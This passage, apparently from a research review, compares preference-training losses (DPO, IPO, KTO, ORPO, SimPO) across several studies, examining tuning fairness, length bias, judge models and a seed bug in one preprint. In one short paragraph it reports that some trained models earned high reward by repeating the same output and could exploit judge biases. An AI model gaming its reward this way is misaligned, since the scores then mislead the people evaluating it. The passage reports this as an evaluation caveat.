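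| SimPO | no | yes | yes | 21.5 | 32.1 |

Length normalization is essential to SimPO. Without it, the win rate fell by 9.6 points on Mistral-Base and 13.0 on Mistral-Instruct, ending well below DPO's in both cases. So dropping the reference policy is not an improvement by itself. DPO's log-ratio cancels part of the effect of length, because long answers have low probabilities under both the policy and the reference model, and a method without a reference policy has to handle length in some other way.

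The model trained without normalization also failed in the way that the argument for averaging predicts. When the chosen answer is shorter than the rejected one, it usually has the higher total log-probability before training, so a loss based on totals provides little training signal. On such pairs, the model gave the rejected answer the higher average log-probability per token. It also learned to favour longer answers in general. On held-out data, the rank correlation between an answer's length and its average log-likelihood was 0.82 without normalization, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO.

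SimPO's main argument is harder to confirm. The argument is that DPO suffers because its reward doesn't match the average log-likelihood that guides generation. If this mismatch were the main problem, DPO with length normalization should suffer from it too, since it still subtracts the reference policy's score. Yet that method scored 21.0% on Mistral-Base, almost as high as SimPO, so length normalization alone produced nearly all of the gain.

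On Mistral-Instruct, length normalization instead lowered DPO's win rate by 5.1 points, while SimPO beat DPO by 5.3 points. Meng and colleagues point out that the Mistral-Base pairs have a strong length bias, while chosen and rejected answers in the Mistral-Instruct data have similar lengths. This explains why normalization didn't help DPO on Mistral-Instruct, but not why it hurt. Tuning could be part of the reason, because averaging shrinks the log-ratios and length-normalized DPO therefore needs a much larger beta.

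Removing the reference policy also had opposite effects on the two models. Among the losses with length normalization and no margin, it lowered the score by 4.2 points on Mistral-Base and raised it by 9.2 on Mistral-Instruct. The standard errors are a little over one point, so sampling error probably doesn't explain either change. The mismatch that Meng and colleagues describe may therefore matter on one of these models, but it can't be a general explanation of why SimPO works.

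The margin added 4.7 points to SimPO's win rate on Mistral-Base but only 1.2 on Mistral-Instruct. Adding it to DPO made no difference on Mistral-Base and lowered the win rate on Mistral-Instruct. This supports the idea that the reference policy already supplies a margin for each pair and that SimPO's fixed margin partly replaces it. Removing the reference policy had hurt performance on Mistral-Base, and the margin made up for the loss. There was no such loss on Mistral-Instruct, so the margin had little effect.

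The best margin also varied. Tuning gave 1.6 for Mistral-Base and 0.3 for Mistral-Instruct, both outside the range that Meng and colleagues recommend. The justification for the margin doesn't determine its size, so this variation is expected.

SimPO's argument from classification correctly predicted that a wider margin would make its reward rank more held-out pairs correctly. But past a certain point, improving ranking accuracy made the model worse. As the margin increased, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose at first and then fell, while the model gave the chosen answers lower probability.

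Rafailov and colleagues also found little or no relation between win rate and how accurately DPO's and SLiC's implicit rewards ranked answers. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. These findings weaken Meng and colleagues' suggestion that SimPO produces better models because its reward is more accurate on held-out pairs.

### What holds SimPO near its starting point?

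SimPO's loss has no term that limits how far the model moves, but Meng and colleagues report that the KL divergence on held-out chosen answers stayed reasonably small. They later showed how much depends on the learning rate by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SimPO at three rates and measuring arithmetic and general knowledge (MMLU) without worked examples in the prompt.

| Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | GSM8K | MMLU |
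|---|---|---|---|
| Before SimPO | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| 0.0000004 | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| 0.0000005 | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| 0.000001 | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

Doubling the learning rate from 0.0000005 raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 9 points but lowered the GSM8K score by nearly 20 and the MMLU score by 7. Someone who looked only at AlpacaEval 2, the chat benchmark, would have chosen the most damaged of the three models, which is the one Meng and colleagues released.

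The missing reference policy doesn't explain all of this. DPO, which has a reference policy, lowered GSM8K accuracy (measured with worked examples in the prompt) from 68.7% to 54.5%, and SimPO lowered it to 55.7% on the same preference data. When Meng and colleagues applied SimPO to Google's Gemma-2-9B-it, GSM8K accuracy stayed at or slightly above its starting level at all three learning rates they tried, and MMLU fell by about a point at most.

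They also suggest that staying close to the reference policy may not help when that policy is weak, because a smaller beta improved results on Mistral-Base. But Gorbatovski and colleagues found that DPO and IPO did better than methods without a reference policy when SFT had used only 1% to 5% of UltraChat, which is when the reference policy was weakest. However, their comparison reused the settings that worked best after full SFT, and ORPO and SimPO may have needed new ones.

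## How did the methods rank in the proposing papers and early comparisons?

The first rankings came from the papers that introduced the methods, and a few outside comparisons followed in 2024 and early 2025. Azar and colleagues did not train any language models with IPO, so the earliest rankings come from the KTO and ORPO papers. Later studies that trained and tuned the methods more equally, such as the one by Gorbatovski and colleagues, revised many of these rankings.

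### KTO and ORPO against their first baselines

The KTO paper's central claim was that KTO did at least as well as its main baseline, DPO. The most striking evidence was a 13.5-point lead on GSM8K, a test of arithmetic. But that experiment used general chat preferences as training data, so a large gap in arithmetic is weak evidence of which method gives better everyday answers.

Hong and colleagues used ORPO to train Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) and the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 and Mistral. On AlpacaEval 2, the Llama-2 model won 9.4% of its comparisons, more than Meta's Llama-2 Chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The best Mistral model won 12.2%. However, Meta had trained its chat models on different data and with full RLHF, so the comparison with them shows that ORPO and its dataset work well together but doesn't isolate the effect of ORPO's loss.

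The same ORPO version of Llama-2 won 81.3% of its comparisons on the first version of AlpacaEval, which compares models against a weaker opponent. So win rates from different papers are comparable only if they come from the same version.

The ORPO paper's more direct test compared ORPO with SFT, PPO and DPO on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, using a reward model as the judge. ORPO consistently beat SFT and often matched or beat PPO and DPO.

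### SimPO's comparison of nine methods

The SimPO paper has the fullest early comparison. Meng and colleagues trained models with SimPO and eight earlier methods, using the same four starting points as in their arithmetic tests. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for the five methods covered here. The last column is from a July 2024 repeat, in which they used a stronger reward model to pick the best and worst sampled answers.

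| Method | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct | Llama-3-Instruct, better labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4 | 17.1 | 6.2 | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 | 48.2 |
| IPO | 11.8 | 20.3 | 14.4 | 35.6 | 46.8 |
| KTO | 13.1 | 24.5 | 14.2 | 33.1 | 34.1 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 24.5 | 12.2 | 28.5 | 38.1 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 | 53.7 |

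SimPO came first and DPO second in every column. SimPO led DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points. The reported standard deviations are about 1 to 1.4 points, so the choice of test questions is unlikely to explain the lead.

The order of the other three methods was much less stable. IPO came last with both Mistral models but third with both Llama models. ORPO was close behind DPO with Mistral-Base and last with Llama-3-Base. ORPO gained 9.6 points with better labels and overtook KTO, which gained 1.0.

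These results also conflict with KTO's main claim. KTO trailed DPO by 2 to 7 points with the original labels and by 14 with the better ones. The conflict may be due to the choice of optimizer, since Meng and colleagues trained every model with Adam, whereas the KTO paper used RMSProp.

The labels mattered about as much as the loss. DPO scored 48.2% with the better labels, higher than SimPO's 44.7% with the original ones. Someone with a limited budget might have gained more by improving the dataset than by replacing DPO.

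The comparison included seven earlier alternatives to DPO. With the original labels, only one of them, R-DPO, ever had a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO, from three of the four starting points and by at most 2.3 points. Meng and colleagues write that many variants "do not empirically present an advantage over standard DPO". I find this more convincing than their claim for SimPO, because a weaker DPO would have made SimPO's lead larger.

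 (The paper's two results tables assign the same three Llama-3-Base scores to different methods among RRHF, SLiC-HF and CPO, but DPO leads all three either way.)

### Other measures of the same models

The methods' ranking depends heavily on the measure. The next table shows the Mistral-Instruct results. The last column averages accuracy on six tasks with known answers, which cover general knowledge, science, commonsense reasoning, truthfulness and arithmetic.

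| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | MT-Bench, GPT-4 as judge | Six-task average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 17.1 | 14.7 | 12.6 | 6.2 | 7.5 | 65.5 |
| DPO | 26.8 | 24.9 | 16.3 | 6.3 | 7.6 | 65.9 |
| IPO | 20.3 | 20.3 | 16.2 | 6.4 | 7.8 | 65.2 |
| KTO | 24.5 | 23.6 | 17.9 | 6.4 | 7.7 | 65.8 |
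| ORPO | 24.5 | 24.9 | 20.8 | 6.4 | 7.7 | 64.4 |
| SimPO | 32.1 | 34.8 | 21.0 | 6.6 | 7.6 | 65.6 |

DPO is second by length-controlled win rate, fourth on Arena-Hard and first on the six tasks. IPO has the lowest win rates but the highest MT-Bench rating from GPT-4. Sampling error probably doesn't explain ORPO's lead over DPO on Arena-Hard, since ORPO's 95% interval (19.1 to 22.5) is entirely above DPO's (15.2 to 18.0).

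The methods' MT-Bench scores barely differ. Meng and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark's small number of questions and to its scoring each answer separately. In the table, switching the judge from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4 raises every model's score by at least one point, while the five methods differ by at most 0.3 under either judge.

Length accounts for some of the disagreement between the other benchmarks. Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO), a reference-free method known for its results in machine translation, beat SimPO on Arena-Hard, scoring 22.6% from the same starting point. Arena-Hard had no length correction, and CPO's answers were about 50% longer than SimPO's. On AlpacaEval 2, CPO beat DPO by 3.9 points in raw win rate but trailed it by 3.0 after correction for length.

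SimPO also benefited from length in this set-up. Its answers on AlpacaEval 2 were 21% longer than DPO's, and correcting for length cut its lead from 9.9 points to 5.3. On Llama-3-Instruct, SimPO's answers were slightly shorter than DPO's, and the correction widened its lead from 2.6 points to 4.4. So longer answers inflate some of SimPO's raw scores but don't explain its advantage in general.

On the six tasks, SimPO never ranked higher than third among the five methods. KTO led on Mistral-Base, DPO on Mistral-Instruct, and ORPO on both Llama models. These rankings depend largely on GSM8K, the arithmetic task. Without it, ORPO falls from first to fourth on Llama-3-Instruct, and SimPO rises from fourth to first on Llama-3-Base.

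### Hugging Face's comparison and the two versions of IPO

Hugging Face, which develops the open training library TRL, compared DPO, IPO and KTO in January 2024. According to the project's description, *Comparing Preference Alignment Algorithms*, the company trained an SFT version of Zephyr on UltraFeedback and the chat model OpenHermes-2.5 on data from OpenOrca. It trained both models with each loss at ten values of beta between 0.01 and 0.9, producing sixty models.

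The search over beta was thorough, but the learning rate stayed fixed, and Meng and colleagues later found that the best learning rate differs between methods. The KTO runs also used a version of the loss for paired data, so they didn't test KTO's main claimed advantage, that it can learn from unpaired data.

Argilla's *RLHF and alternatives* (2024) reports that, on MT-Bench, IPO helped with Zephyr but not with OpenHermes, and that more experiments were needed.

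IPO's result reportedly changed after Hugging Face corrected its code, which had summed the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens instead of averaging them. Argilla mentions a "discrepancy" that required users to install the development version of TRL to use IPO. Hugging Face's current *DPO Trainer* documentation states that the IPO loss averages over tokens, while the DPO loss sums over them.

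The choice makes a big difference. Suppose both answers have $n$ tokens, and $h$ is the gap between their total log-ratios. Then

$$\left(\frac{h}{n} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\left(h - \frac{n}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

so averaging multiplies the target for the total gap by $n$. With $\tau$ at 0.1 and answers of 200 tokens, the target rises from 5 to 1,000. Summing asks for a gap of only 0.025 per token, which a model can reach while barely changing. Averaging asks for 5 per token, which it may never reach. A range of $\tau$ that suits one version could therefore suit the other badly.

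Averaging amounts to using a much smaller $\tau$ when the answers have equal length, and when their lengths differ it also breaks IPO's derivation, which uses the probability of the whole answer. Hugging Face attributes the averaging to the IPO paper, but the loss that Azar and colleagues derive doesn't contain it. Scores for the averaged version are therefore not quite a test of the version that the proof covers.

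The same uncertainty affects the IPO scores in the SimPO paper. Meng and colleagues give the summed formula, but they based their training on Hugging Face's code, so we can't tell from the formula which version they ran.

### Outside tests on reasoning and other skills

Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024) did not propose a preference loss of their own in *PORT*. They trained Falcon2-11B on the worked solutions in GSM8K to improve its arithmetic. They split each solution into steps, used the correct step as the chosen answer, and made the rejected answer by replacing the step's digits at random. For example, "2 + 3 = 5" might be paired with "7 + 1 = 4".

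SFT alone scored 55.43% on GSM8K's test questions. DPO raised this to 58.91%, while IPO scored 56.40%, ORPO 55.42% and KTO 54.59%. With 1,319 questions, each score has a sampling error of about 1.4 points. DPO's lead over KTO is probably real, but the differences among IPO, ORPO, KTO and SFT are too small to rank them.

This reverses the result in the KTO paper, where KTO had a large lead over DPO on the same benchmark. The training data may explain the difference. Putting random digits into a step almost always makes it wrong, so the labels in *PORT* contain very little noise, and Ethayarajh and colleagues had predicted that DPO would do better than KTO on clean data. Few other early results were predicted from a derivation.

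In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2025) tested DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO on 13 benchmarks, training with SFT, without SFT, and from an instruction-tuned model. Their main findings are more about how the models were trained than about which method was used. Small subsets of the training data were often enough for near-optimal performance, and starting from an instruction-tuned model improved truthfulness.

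They also found that preference training improved mathematical problem-solving but did little for complex reasoning. But in the SimPO paper, GSM8K accuracy fell in 17 of the 20 combinations of a starting point with one of our five methods. If the set-up can determine whether preference training helps or harms arithmetic, a ranking from one set-up doesn't reliably predict the ranking in another.

### How much could tuning explain?

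People who propose a method usually know how to tune it, and they have less reason to spend effort tuning its rivals. Meng and colleagues suggest that earlier papers may have undertuned their baselines, and they searched four learning rates for each method. Niklas Muennighoff, who co-wrote the KTO paper, advised them on the KTO runs. Meng and colleagues also chose the sampling temperature for Llama-3-Base by testing DPO and then used it for every method, which if anything favours DPO.

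The published hyperparameter ranges still allowed more settings for SimPO than for the other methods. At each learning rate, SimPO had 12 combinations of beta and margin, IPO and ORPO had 4 settings each, and DPO and KTO had 3 each. Over four learning rates, that is up to 48 runs for SimPO and 12 for DPO.

Choosing the best of more runs raises the top score even when all settings are equally good. If runs differed only by random errors of 1.2 points, the best of 48 would beat the best of 12 by about 0.7 points on average, which is too small to explain SimPO's lead. A more serious possibility is that good settings for the baselines lay outside the ranges searched. For DPO, the search included no beta above 0.1.

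The results also don't show how much a score would change if someone repeated the training with a different random seed, because the paper gives one score for each method and starting point. The standard deviations for AlpacaEval 2 are about what one would expect from 805 questions, so they don't measure this variation. It could easily change the order of methods that are a point or two apart, such as KTO and ORPO on Mistral-Base.

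### Judge models and human voters

GPT-4 judged the three chat benchmarks and also supplied the preference labels in UltraFeedback. A high win rate in the two Base set-ups therefore partly measures how well a method reproduces the preferences of one family of models.

Correcting for length doesn't remove a preference for detail or formatting. One AlpacaEval 2 question is what language people speak in Argentina. The SimPO model trained from Llama-3-Base replied in one sentence that it is Argentine Spanish. The one trained from Llama-3-Instruct added a numbered list on pronouns, slang and pronunciation. Meng and colleagues present the longer answer as better, though someone who only wanted to know the language might prefer the shorter one.

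The strongest evidence for SimPO that doesn't rely on automatic judges comes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. In September 2024, the SimPO team's version of Gemma-2-9B-it ranked 25th, first among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, while the original model ranked 36th.

This is good evidence that real users found the model better after SimPO training. It also shows that a judge model's scores can differ greatly from a human ranking. On AlpacaEval 2, the SimPO model had a length-controlled win rate of 72.4%, above the 55.0% of GPT-4 Turbo's April 2024 version, but human voters ranked the SimPO model 25th.

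Meng and colleagues submitted only the SimPO model to Arena, so the result there doesn't show that SimPO beats DPO. They also trained Gemma with DPO, which raised its AlpacaEval 2 score from 51.1% to 67.8%, almost four-fifths of SimPO's improvement. On Arena-Hard the two were practically level, at 58.9% for DPO and 59.1% for SimPO.

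## What happened to the rankings under matched training and tuning?

SimPO beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in its own paper, but the paper also searched more widely over settings for SimPO than for DPO, so tuning may explain some of the lead. A matched comparison reduces this doubt by giving every method the same model, data and pipeline, and comparable tuning.

Three later studies tried to compare the methods under matched training and tuning. Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned eight losses on summarization, chat and mathematics. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) reports over 3,500 training runs with 17 algorithms on small models. In a single-author preprint, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained models on arithmetic with 20 losses, using five random seeds for each, but didn't tune the losses separately.

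### Eight losses in one pipeline

Gorbatovski and colleagues started every method from the same SFT model and then trained on preference pairs alone. ORPO therefore ran as a two-stage method, and its loss had a beta and no SFT term, unlike the loss Hong and colleagues proposed.

DPO, IPO, SimPO and this version of ORPO are pairwise losses, which depend only on the difference between two answers' scores. The other four, APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT, are pointwise losses, which push each answer's score up or down separately. KTO wasn't included. The search covered at least six values of beta for every loss and, in most cases, three or four learning rates.

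The easiest task was summarizing Reddit posts with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. GPT-4o compared 500 of each model's summaries with those in the dataset. The SFT model won 35.6% of the time, DPO 91.2%, IPO 91.4%, SimPO 91.6% and ORPO 90.2%. APO-Zero had the highest win rate, at 92.6%, and apart from SFT, only ASFT fell below 90%. In the February 2025 version of their paper, Gorbatovski and colleagues report that APO-Zero won 463 comparisons and ORPO 451. A difference of 12 in 500 is too small to rank the two methods.

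The chat experiments used UltraChat for SFT and UltraFeedback for preferences. The table shows each loss's best length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 for the 3B and 8B Llama models. It also gives the 8B model's scores on Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, with Kimi K2.5 as the MT-Bench judge.

| Loss | Type | AlpacaEval 2, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 8B | Arena-Hard, 8B | MT-Bench, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
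| SFT only | | 5.0 | 10.3 | 2.6 | 4.14 |
| DPO | pairwise | 11.4 | 26.8 | 19.0 | 5.31 |
| IPO | pairwise | 11.2 | 28.2 | 19.1 | 5.22 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 10.6 | 27.7 | 21.5 | 5.31 |
| ORPO | pairwise | 10.7 | 28.3 | 20.9 | 5.52 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 10.4 | 23.2 | 17.3 | 5.16 |
| NCA | pointwise | 10.3 | 23.2 | 15.1 | 5.09 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 10.6 | 23.2 | 15.2 | 5.14 |
| ASFT | pointwise | 10.6 | 20.8 | 13.5 | 4.96 |

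The 8-billion-parameter models trained with the four pairwise losses score within 1.4 points of each other on AlpacaEval 2, and each score has a standard error of about 0.8. SimPO's lead over DPO has shrunk to 0.8 points. On Arena-Hard the lead is 2.5 points, but the 95% intervals overlap (19.6 to 23.4 for SimPO and 17.1 to 20.8 for DPO).

The closest earlier result is the SimPO paper's Llama-3-Base set-up, which used the same two datasets. SimPO came first there, almost ten points ahead of ORPO in last place. In the newer study, SimPO scored 5.7 points higher than it had before, DPO 8.6, IPO 13.8 and ORPO 16.1. Part of the increase comes from a better starting point, because Gorbatovski and colleagues used Llama 3.1 and their SFT model scored 4.1 points higher. That could account for most of SimPO's improvement, but not most of IPO's or ORPO's.

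ORPO had a different loss this time, but DPO and IPO had the same formulas and a wider hyperparameter search. DPO's best beta was 0.003 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 0.005 with Mistral-7B. Meng and colleagues had tried nothing below 0.01, which supports the suspicion that good settings for the baselines lay outside their search range. The two studies differ in other ways too, so we can't tell how much of SimPO's original lead came from tuning.

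IPO performed best at a setting of 0.001 with both of these models. At that setting, the target gap between the two log-ratios is 500, which training is unlikely to reach on answers of a few hundred tokens. IPO did well here, but probably without the restraint that Azar and colleagues designed it to provide.

### How equal was the tuning?

For the 8-billion-parameter model, the search covered 24 combinations of beta and learning rate for ORPO, 18 each for DPO and IPO, and only seven for SimPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues used a single learning rate for SimPO because Meng and colleagues had already tuned it on the same data at the same model size.

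Each score in the table is also the method's best result on the benchmark itself, so a larger search gives more chances of a lucky score. If runs differed only by random errors of 0.8 points, the best of 24 runs would beat the best of seven by about half a point on average, compared with ORPO's 0.6-point lead over SimPO.

Averaging each method's three best configurations puts IPO first with 27.1%, followed by SimPO with 27.0%, DPO with 26.2% and ORPO with 25.7%. ORPO drops from first to last because its best run was well above its next two. Someone who can try only a few configurations would therefore have less reason to choose ORPO than its first place in the table suggests.

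Gorbatovski and colleagues also observe that losses with a reference policy are generally more stable across settings, but this doesn't raise their peak scores, so comparing only peak scores doesn't show the advantage.

### Pairwise and pointwise losses

The pointwise losses did worse than the pairwise ones in the 8-billion-parameter experiment. To test this, Gorbatovski and colleagues considered all 70 ways of splitting the eight methods into two groups of four. The split into pointwise and pairwise methods produced the largest gap in average score on each of the four measures, which gives a p-value of 1/70, or 0.014.

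This is the lowest value the test can return. It means every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one, which would be unusual if the labels were arbitrary. The four measures aren't independent evidence, because they all score the same eight models. But the pattern also held for Mistral-7B, where IPO had the best length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 (24.5%) and SimPO had the best Arena-Hard score (22.3%).

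With the 3-billion-parameter model, every pairwise loss scored higher than every other loss on Arena-Hard and in raw AlpacaEval 2 win rates. There was no such separation on MT-Bench, and it was unclear in AlpacaEval 2 win rates corrected for length. The advantage of pairwise losses therefore depends on the model and the measure.

Comparing whole groups can't rule out other differences between the losses as the cause. ORPO and ASFT are a cleaner test because both score an answer by its log-odds, but only ORPO compares the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. ORPO scored 7.4 points higher than ASFT on AlpacaEval 2.

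Whether a loss used log-ratios or log-odds mattered less. Of the two odds-based losses, ORPO was slightly ahead of DPO and IPO in the 8-billion-parameter experiment, while ASFT was behind the other pointwise losses. The evidence is limited because each group had only one odds-based loss, but it doesn't support Hong and colleagues' argument that odds are a better choice than probability ratios.

The study also contains indirect evidence about KTO. If KTO's reference point is zero and both of its weights are 1, its loss on a chosen and a rejected answer is

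$$1 - \sigma(\beta r_w) + \sigma(\beta r_l)$$

where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the two log-ratios. Apart from the constant, this is APO-Zero's loss. APO-Zero trailed DPO by 3.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 with 8 billion parameters, and KTO had trailed DPO by 2 to 7 points in the SimPO paper when both used the original labels. KTO's estimated reference point might have helped, as it did a little in Ethayarajh and colleagues' ablation, but APO-Zero is the closest thing to a tuned KTO in this study.

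### The same losses on mathematics

Gorbatovski and colleagues repeated the comparison using Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. They trained the models on worked solutions to math problems and tested them on six benchmarks with known answers. The table shows the average over all six and the score on GSM8K alone.

| Method | Average, 7B | GSM8K, 7B | Average, 14B | GSM8K, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
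| SFT only | 22.2 | 66.8 | 24.0 | 71.6 |
| DPO | 30.2 | 83.0 | 32.8 | 87.3 |
| IPO | 30.0 | 82.4 | 32.3 | 86.6 |
| ORPO | 29.7 | 83.0 | 32.8 | 86.9 |
| SimPO | 28.9 | 78.9 | 31.5 | 85.9 |

SimPO came last of the four at both sizes, although this time it had an especially wide search over beta, margin and learning rate. The average scores have standard deviations of at most 0.7 points across four random seeds. The seeds seem to vary how the models sample answers rather than how they were trained, so retraining could change the scores by more.

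In the 14-billion-parameter model, SimPO trailed DPO mainly because of one benchmark, Minerva, where it scored 18.2% and DPO scored 23.7%. The two methods scored about the same on MATH500 and AMC23, so it would be too strong to claim that SimPO is generally worse at mathematics.

SimPO's best beta was between 0.5 and 2 on chat and summarization, but 20 on mathematics for both Qwen models. Since 20 was the largest value in the main search, an even larger one might have done better. ORPO's best value fell from between 0.2 and 0.7 on chat and summarization to 0.005 or less on mathematics. Anyone who reused a good chat setting for mathematics could have got a poor result and blamed the loss function.

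At 14 billion parameters, every pairwise loss again beat every pointwise one. At 7 billion, the two groups overlapped, and Cal-DPO, a pointwise loss, did better than SimPO, a pairwise one. Gorbatovski and colleagues also trained pairwise and pointwise versions of two other scoring formulas. The pairwise version had the higher average in all four comparisons, by 0.2 to 0.3 points at 7 billion parameters and by 0.9 to 2.4 points at 14 billion.

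### A wider sweep on a smaller model

Spangher and colleagues used Gemma models with 2 billion parameters to compare direct losses such as DPO with reinforcement learning and with methods that imitate the best of several sampled answers. For each algorithm, they consulted its developers and then tried three values of each of three settings. They did not test SimPO or ORPO.

They trained on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, then measured how often a model's answers beat those of its SFT starting point on 200 prompts. The table covers the three direct methods of interest and two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO. GRPO scores several answers to the same prompt and rewards those above the group's average.

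| Method | Summaries, 2B judge | Helpfulness and harmlessness, 2B judge | Summaries, 7B judge | Helpfulness and harmlessness, 7B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 62 | 67 | 69 | 69 |
| IPO | 66 | 48 | 69 | 51 |
| KTO | 52 | 56 | 57 | 59 |
| PPO | 54 | 57 | 58 | 59 |
| GRPO | 65 | 63 | 75 | 68 |

Spangher and colleagues list IPO among the "consistently top-performing" algorithms, together with DPO, GRPO, REINFORCE and Best-of-N, but their table doesn't support including IPO. IPO tied for first on summaries with the smaller judge, but on helpfulness and harmlessness it was no better than the SFT model under either judge. DPO scored well above the SFT model in all four columns.

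KTO trailed DPO by 10 to 12 points everywhere. Each win rate has a sampling error of about 3.4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. This is some of the strongest evidence against the claim that KTO generally matches DPO, but the two methods had different kinds of data because DPO ran online and collected new preferences during training. Song and colleagues' work on coverage gives a reason to expect this to help. The result is therefore weak evidence of how KTO compares with the usual offline DPO.

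Another weakness is the judge, which Spangher and colleagues estimate was right about 70% of the time. If its mistakes were random, they would shrink real differences between methods to 40% of their size but wouldn't create false ones. A model that was truly better on every prompt, for example, would win only 70% of comparisons. But a judge from the same model family as the reward model might share its biases, and a method could then score well by exploiting them. Spangher and colleagues warn of a similar problem, since some models earned high rewards while repeating the same output.

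It's also unclear how closely the paper's version of IPO matches the derived loss. The paper describes IPO's special setting as a regularization weight, and the best value on helpfulness and harmlessness was 0. In Azar and colleagues' formula, a $\tau$ of 0 would make the target infinite, so this setting must do something else. The paper doesn't print the losses, which makes IPO's poor result hard to interpret.

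### Twenty losses at one setting each

Li wrote one framework in which the losses share all the other code, and held most settings constant. The models were Qwen2.5-Instruct, and the preference pairs came from the models' own attempts at GSM8K's training problems. In the largest experiment, Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO and 19 other losses, using five seeds for each.

| Loss | Mean accuracy on GSM8K | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p-value |
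|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 0.8 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.5 | 2.1 | +0.7 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.8 | 2.3 | | |
| SimPO | 38.2 | 2.1 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

ORPO ranked first and SimPO last among all 20 losses. Testing 19 losses against DPO raises the odds that at least one beats it by chance, so Li applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. Only SimPO's deficit was significant at the resulting threshold of 0.0026. Li concludes that changing the loss gives negligible gains and that practitioners can safely use ordinary DPO.

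The experiment is too small to support this. Li claims an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.8 standard deviations, which the paper equates with 1 percentage point. But with five runs per group, an effect of that size gives a t-statistic centred on about 1.3, and the corrected threshold is about 4.3. The chance of detecting it is therefore around 2%, and would be only about 20% even without the correction.

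A loss would need to beat DPO by about 3.4 standard deviations, or nearly 8 points given the spread Li reports for DPO, to have an 80% chance of passing the corrected test. So ORPO's lead of 4.1 points could be real and still fail the test. Without the correction, the 95% interval for that lead runs from about 1 to 7 points, though picking the best of 19 results tends to exaggerate the winner's lead.

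Li also argues that tuning is unlikely to change the conclusion, because the top loss had an effect size above 2 and still didn't reach significance. But a large effect that fails a strict test suggests that the test had too little data.

Another possible reason for ORPO's lead is the SFT term in its loss, which kept the model imitating correct solutions. In Li's separate comparison of eight algorithms on models of up to four sizes, SFT was the best offline method at 1.5 billion parameters, with 54.4%. If the SFT term accounts for most of ORPO's lead, the result would be evidence that the term helps with arithmetic, which agrees with the SimPO paper's results, but would provide little evidence about the odds ratio.

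### The seed bug

Changing the random seed is supposed to change the order of the training data, so that comparing runs shows how much a result depends on chance. Li found that the framework never passed the seed to the component that shuffles the data. Runs with different seeds therefore saw the examples in the same order and usually produced identical models. DPO, for example, scored 51.18% with each of three seeds.

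Li deserves credit for reporting this bug and warning other researchers about it, but the comparison of 20 losses still contains a contradiction. Li states that 12 of them ended with byte-identical training losses across all five seeds. Identical models should have identical accuracy, because the evaluation always chose the most likely next token. Yet every loss in the results table has a standard deviation of at least 0.6 points. Li doesn't explain this variation, and the p-values depend on it.

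After fixing the bug, Li retrained SFT, DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO with three seeds each. These are the most trustworthy results at this size. IPO averaged 52.2% and DPO 49.1%. IPO's worst run was 2.4 points above DPO's best. KTO averaged 51.2%, but its runs ranged from 48.9% to 53.2%. SimPO was still last, with 38.7%.

Three runs are few, and DPO and IPO both used a beta of 0.1, which doesn't mean the same thing in both losses. Still, the corrected runs give moderate evidence that IPO beat DPO at these settings, and they don't show that the loss makes no difference.

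In the summary, Li estimates that changing the loss has an effect of about 1 point. This is hard to reconcile with a table in which the 20 losses range from 38.2% to 53.9%. Even without SimPO, the range is 12 points.

### SimPO with a beta of 0.1

Li says the losses were run with their published default settings, but SimPO had a margin of 0.5 and a beta of 0.1, below the 2.0 to 2.5 that Meng and colleagues recommend for beta.

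Dividing the margin by beta gives the target gap between the chosen and rejected answers in average log-probability per token. At Li's setting the gap is 5, so the chosen answer's average token should be about 148 times as likely as the rejected answer's. Under the recommended settings the gap is between 0.2 and 0.75, so it should be 1.2 to 2.1 times as likely. Gorbatovski and colleagues' best SimPO models had gaps between 0.05 and 0.8.

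In the earlier worked example, the two answers had average log-probabilities of −1.0 and −0.9. To meet Li's margin by changing only the rejected answer, training would have to cut that answer's average token probability from 41% to 0.25%. The model would then have to give most of the answer's ordinary words probabilities as low as those it gives to mistakes.

A low beta also prevents the loss from concentrating on difficult pairs. A pair's influence on training is proportional to $\sigma(\gamma - \beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the chosen answer's lead in average log-probability. With Li's settings, this factor is 0.65 for a pair the model gets wrong by 1 and 0.60 for one it gets right by 1. With beta at 2 and the same $\gamma$, the values are 0.92 and 0.18. Li's version of SimPO therefore keeps pushing apart pairs that the model already ranks correctly, and it has no reference policy to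 limit the damage.

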